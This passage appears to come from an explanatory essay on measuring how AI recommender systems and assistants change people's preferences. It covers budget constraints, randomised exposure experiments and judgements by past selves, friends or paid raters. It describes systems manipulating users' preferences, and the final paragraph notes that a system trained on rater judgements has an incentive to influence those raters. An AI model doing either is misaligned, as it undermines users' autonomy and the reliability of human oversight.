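Suppose a music service measures a person's preferences by their liking for music, which would stay at 0.5 without the service. The distance from that baseline can never exceed 0.4, and there is a total budget of 1 for the monthly distances. If the service raises the person's liking by 0.1 a month, the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which use up the budget in four months. If it raises liking by 0.1 once and the change lasts, the budget runs out after ten months. A small lasting change can therefore use as much of the budget as a larger temporary one. This rule may be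 sensible for a system meant to leave people alone, but it would count against a teacher whose pupils kept their love of music.

The rule can also miss influence because it compares average preferences. A service that was equally likely to push a person towards either of two opposite political extremes could leave the average unchanged, and so appear to have had no influence.

Kanwal and Tran also require that the system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out the conspiracy theories and the false review, provided that someone can say what the facts are, but not the phone game. Another constraint limits how dissatisfied the person can be with what happened, judged by the preferences they have at the end. Bob the conspiracy theorist would have no complaint, so only the other constraints protect him. Kanwal and Tran present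 the list as one possible set and leave others to choose the distance measure, the limits and the baseline.

### Randomised exposure

Researchers can also estimate what would have happened without a system by randomly giving it to some people and withholding it from others. Kanwal and Tran cite two older experiments on Facebook. In one, changing what 689,003 users saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their posts. In the other, randomly chosen people deactivated their accounts before the 2018 American election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

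Such experiments can show that a system caused a change, which Bob's viewing history cannot. They depend on the comparison group being unaffected, but someone who leaves Facebook still talks to friends who use it. They also have to last long enough for habits to form, and the researchers need a measure of preferences that does not come from behaviour on the platform.

Researchers could test the music service by giving half the listeners a feed full of Bach for three months and then giving everyone the same feed. If the Bach group still chose more Bach a year later, the service would have had a lasting effect on them. Researchers could not tell from this experiment whether the listeners had gained a new skill or a new liking, or whether the change was welcome. Someone who thinks citizens should follow the news could regard part of the deactivation study's result as a loss.

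### Asking people outside the system

Another option is to ask people whom the system has not influenced. For Bob, the closest such person is himself before the influence began. He could say in advance which changes he would accept, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse unhealthy food. This assumes that people can foresee how they might change and that their earlier statements should bind them later.

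The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a nudge is acceptable if the person agrees, both before and after it, that it is beneficial. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose a weaker test, which requires only that the person judge themselves better off after the nudge. Bob's conversion passes their test but fails Pettigrew's. However, Pettigrew's test would also rule out the trainer's nudge if Diana, while tired, still thought it was a bad idea.

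Friends and relatives may be better placed to judge. Brown argues that people come to understand themselves largely through the advice of others who know them well. A mother might ask her proud, brash son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. A friend who has known Bob for years may notice that he has stopped doing things he used to enjoy. Relying on the friend's judgement assumes that the friend's own preferences don't bias it. It also assumes that the friend doesn't use the same system, but if the service has a billion users, the friend probably does.

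Developers could instead pay strangers to judge transcripts of Bob's conversations. Strangers may recognise a lie, but they know little about what Bob used to care about. Carroll and colleagues also note that training the system on these judgements gives it a direct incentive to influence the raters.
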